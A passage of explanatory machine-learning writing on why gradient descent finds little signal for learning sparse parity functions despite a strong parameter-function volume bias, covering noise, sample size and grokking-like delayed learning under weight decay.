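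So parameter volume favours the right answer about as strongly as it could, but gradient descent has almost no signal leading to it. There are about ten billion ways to choose ten bits out of 50, and testing one choice gives no information about the others. A network of this size has only about 5,000 weights, so training would probably stall at a high loss instead of memorising the examples. This is a calculation, not an experiment, but it shows that a strong parameter-function bias does not guarantee that training succeeds. The loss also has to slope towards the large-volume functions, and for parity with many relevant bits there is almost no such slope.

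Random noise doesn't provide the missing signal. An undirected search through the weights would take time exponential in n, which is slower than gradient descent is on small cases. Much more data does help, because a batch of somewhat more than n^k examples makes the gradient precise enough to reveal the relevant bits in one step. For ten relevant bits out of 50, that would be about 10^17 examples.

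Longer training with weight decay helped in easier cases. When Barak and colleagues limited the number of examples, some networks first memorised them and much later learned the correct parity, as in grokking. Nobody has measured whether, at those sample sizes, the correct parity already occupied most of the parameter volume that fits the examples. If it did, the loss landscape delayed a solution that was already the most probable under the posterior. Otherwise, weight decay led the network to a function that random sampling would probably have missed.
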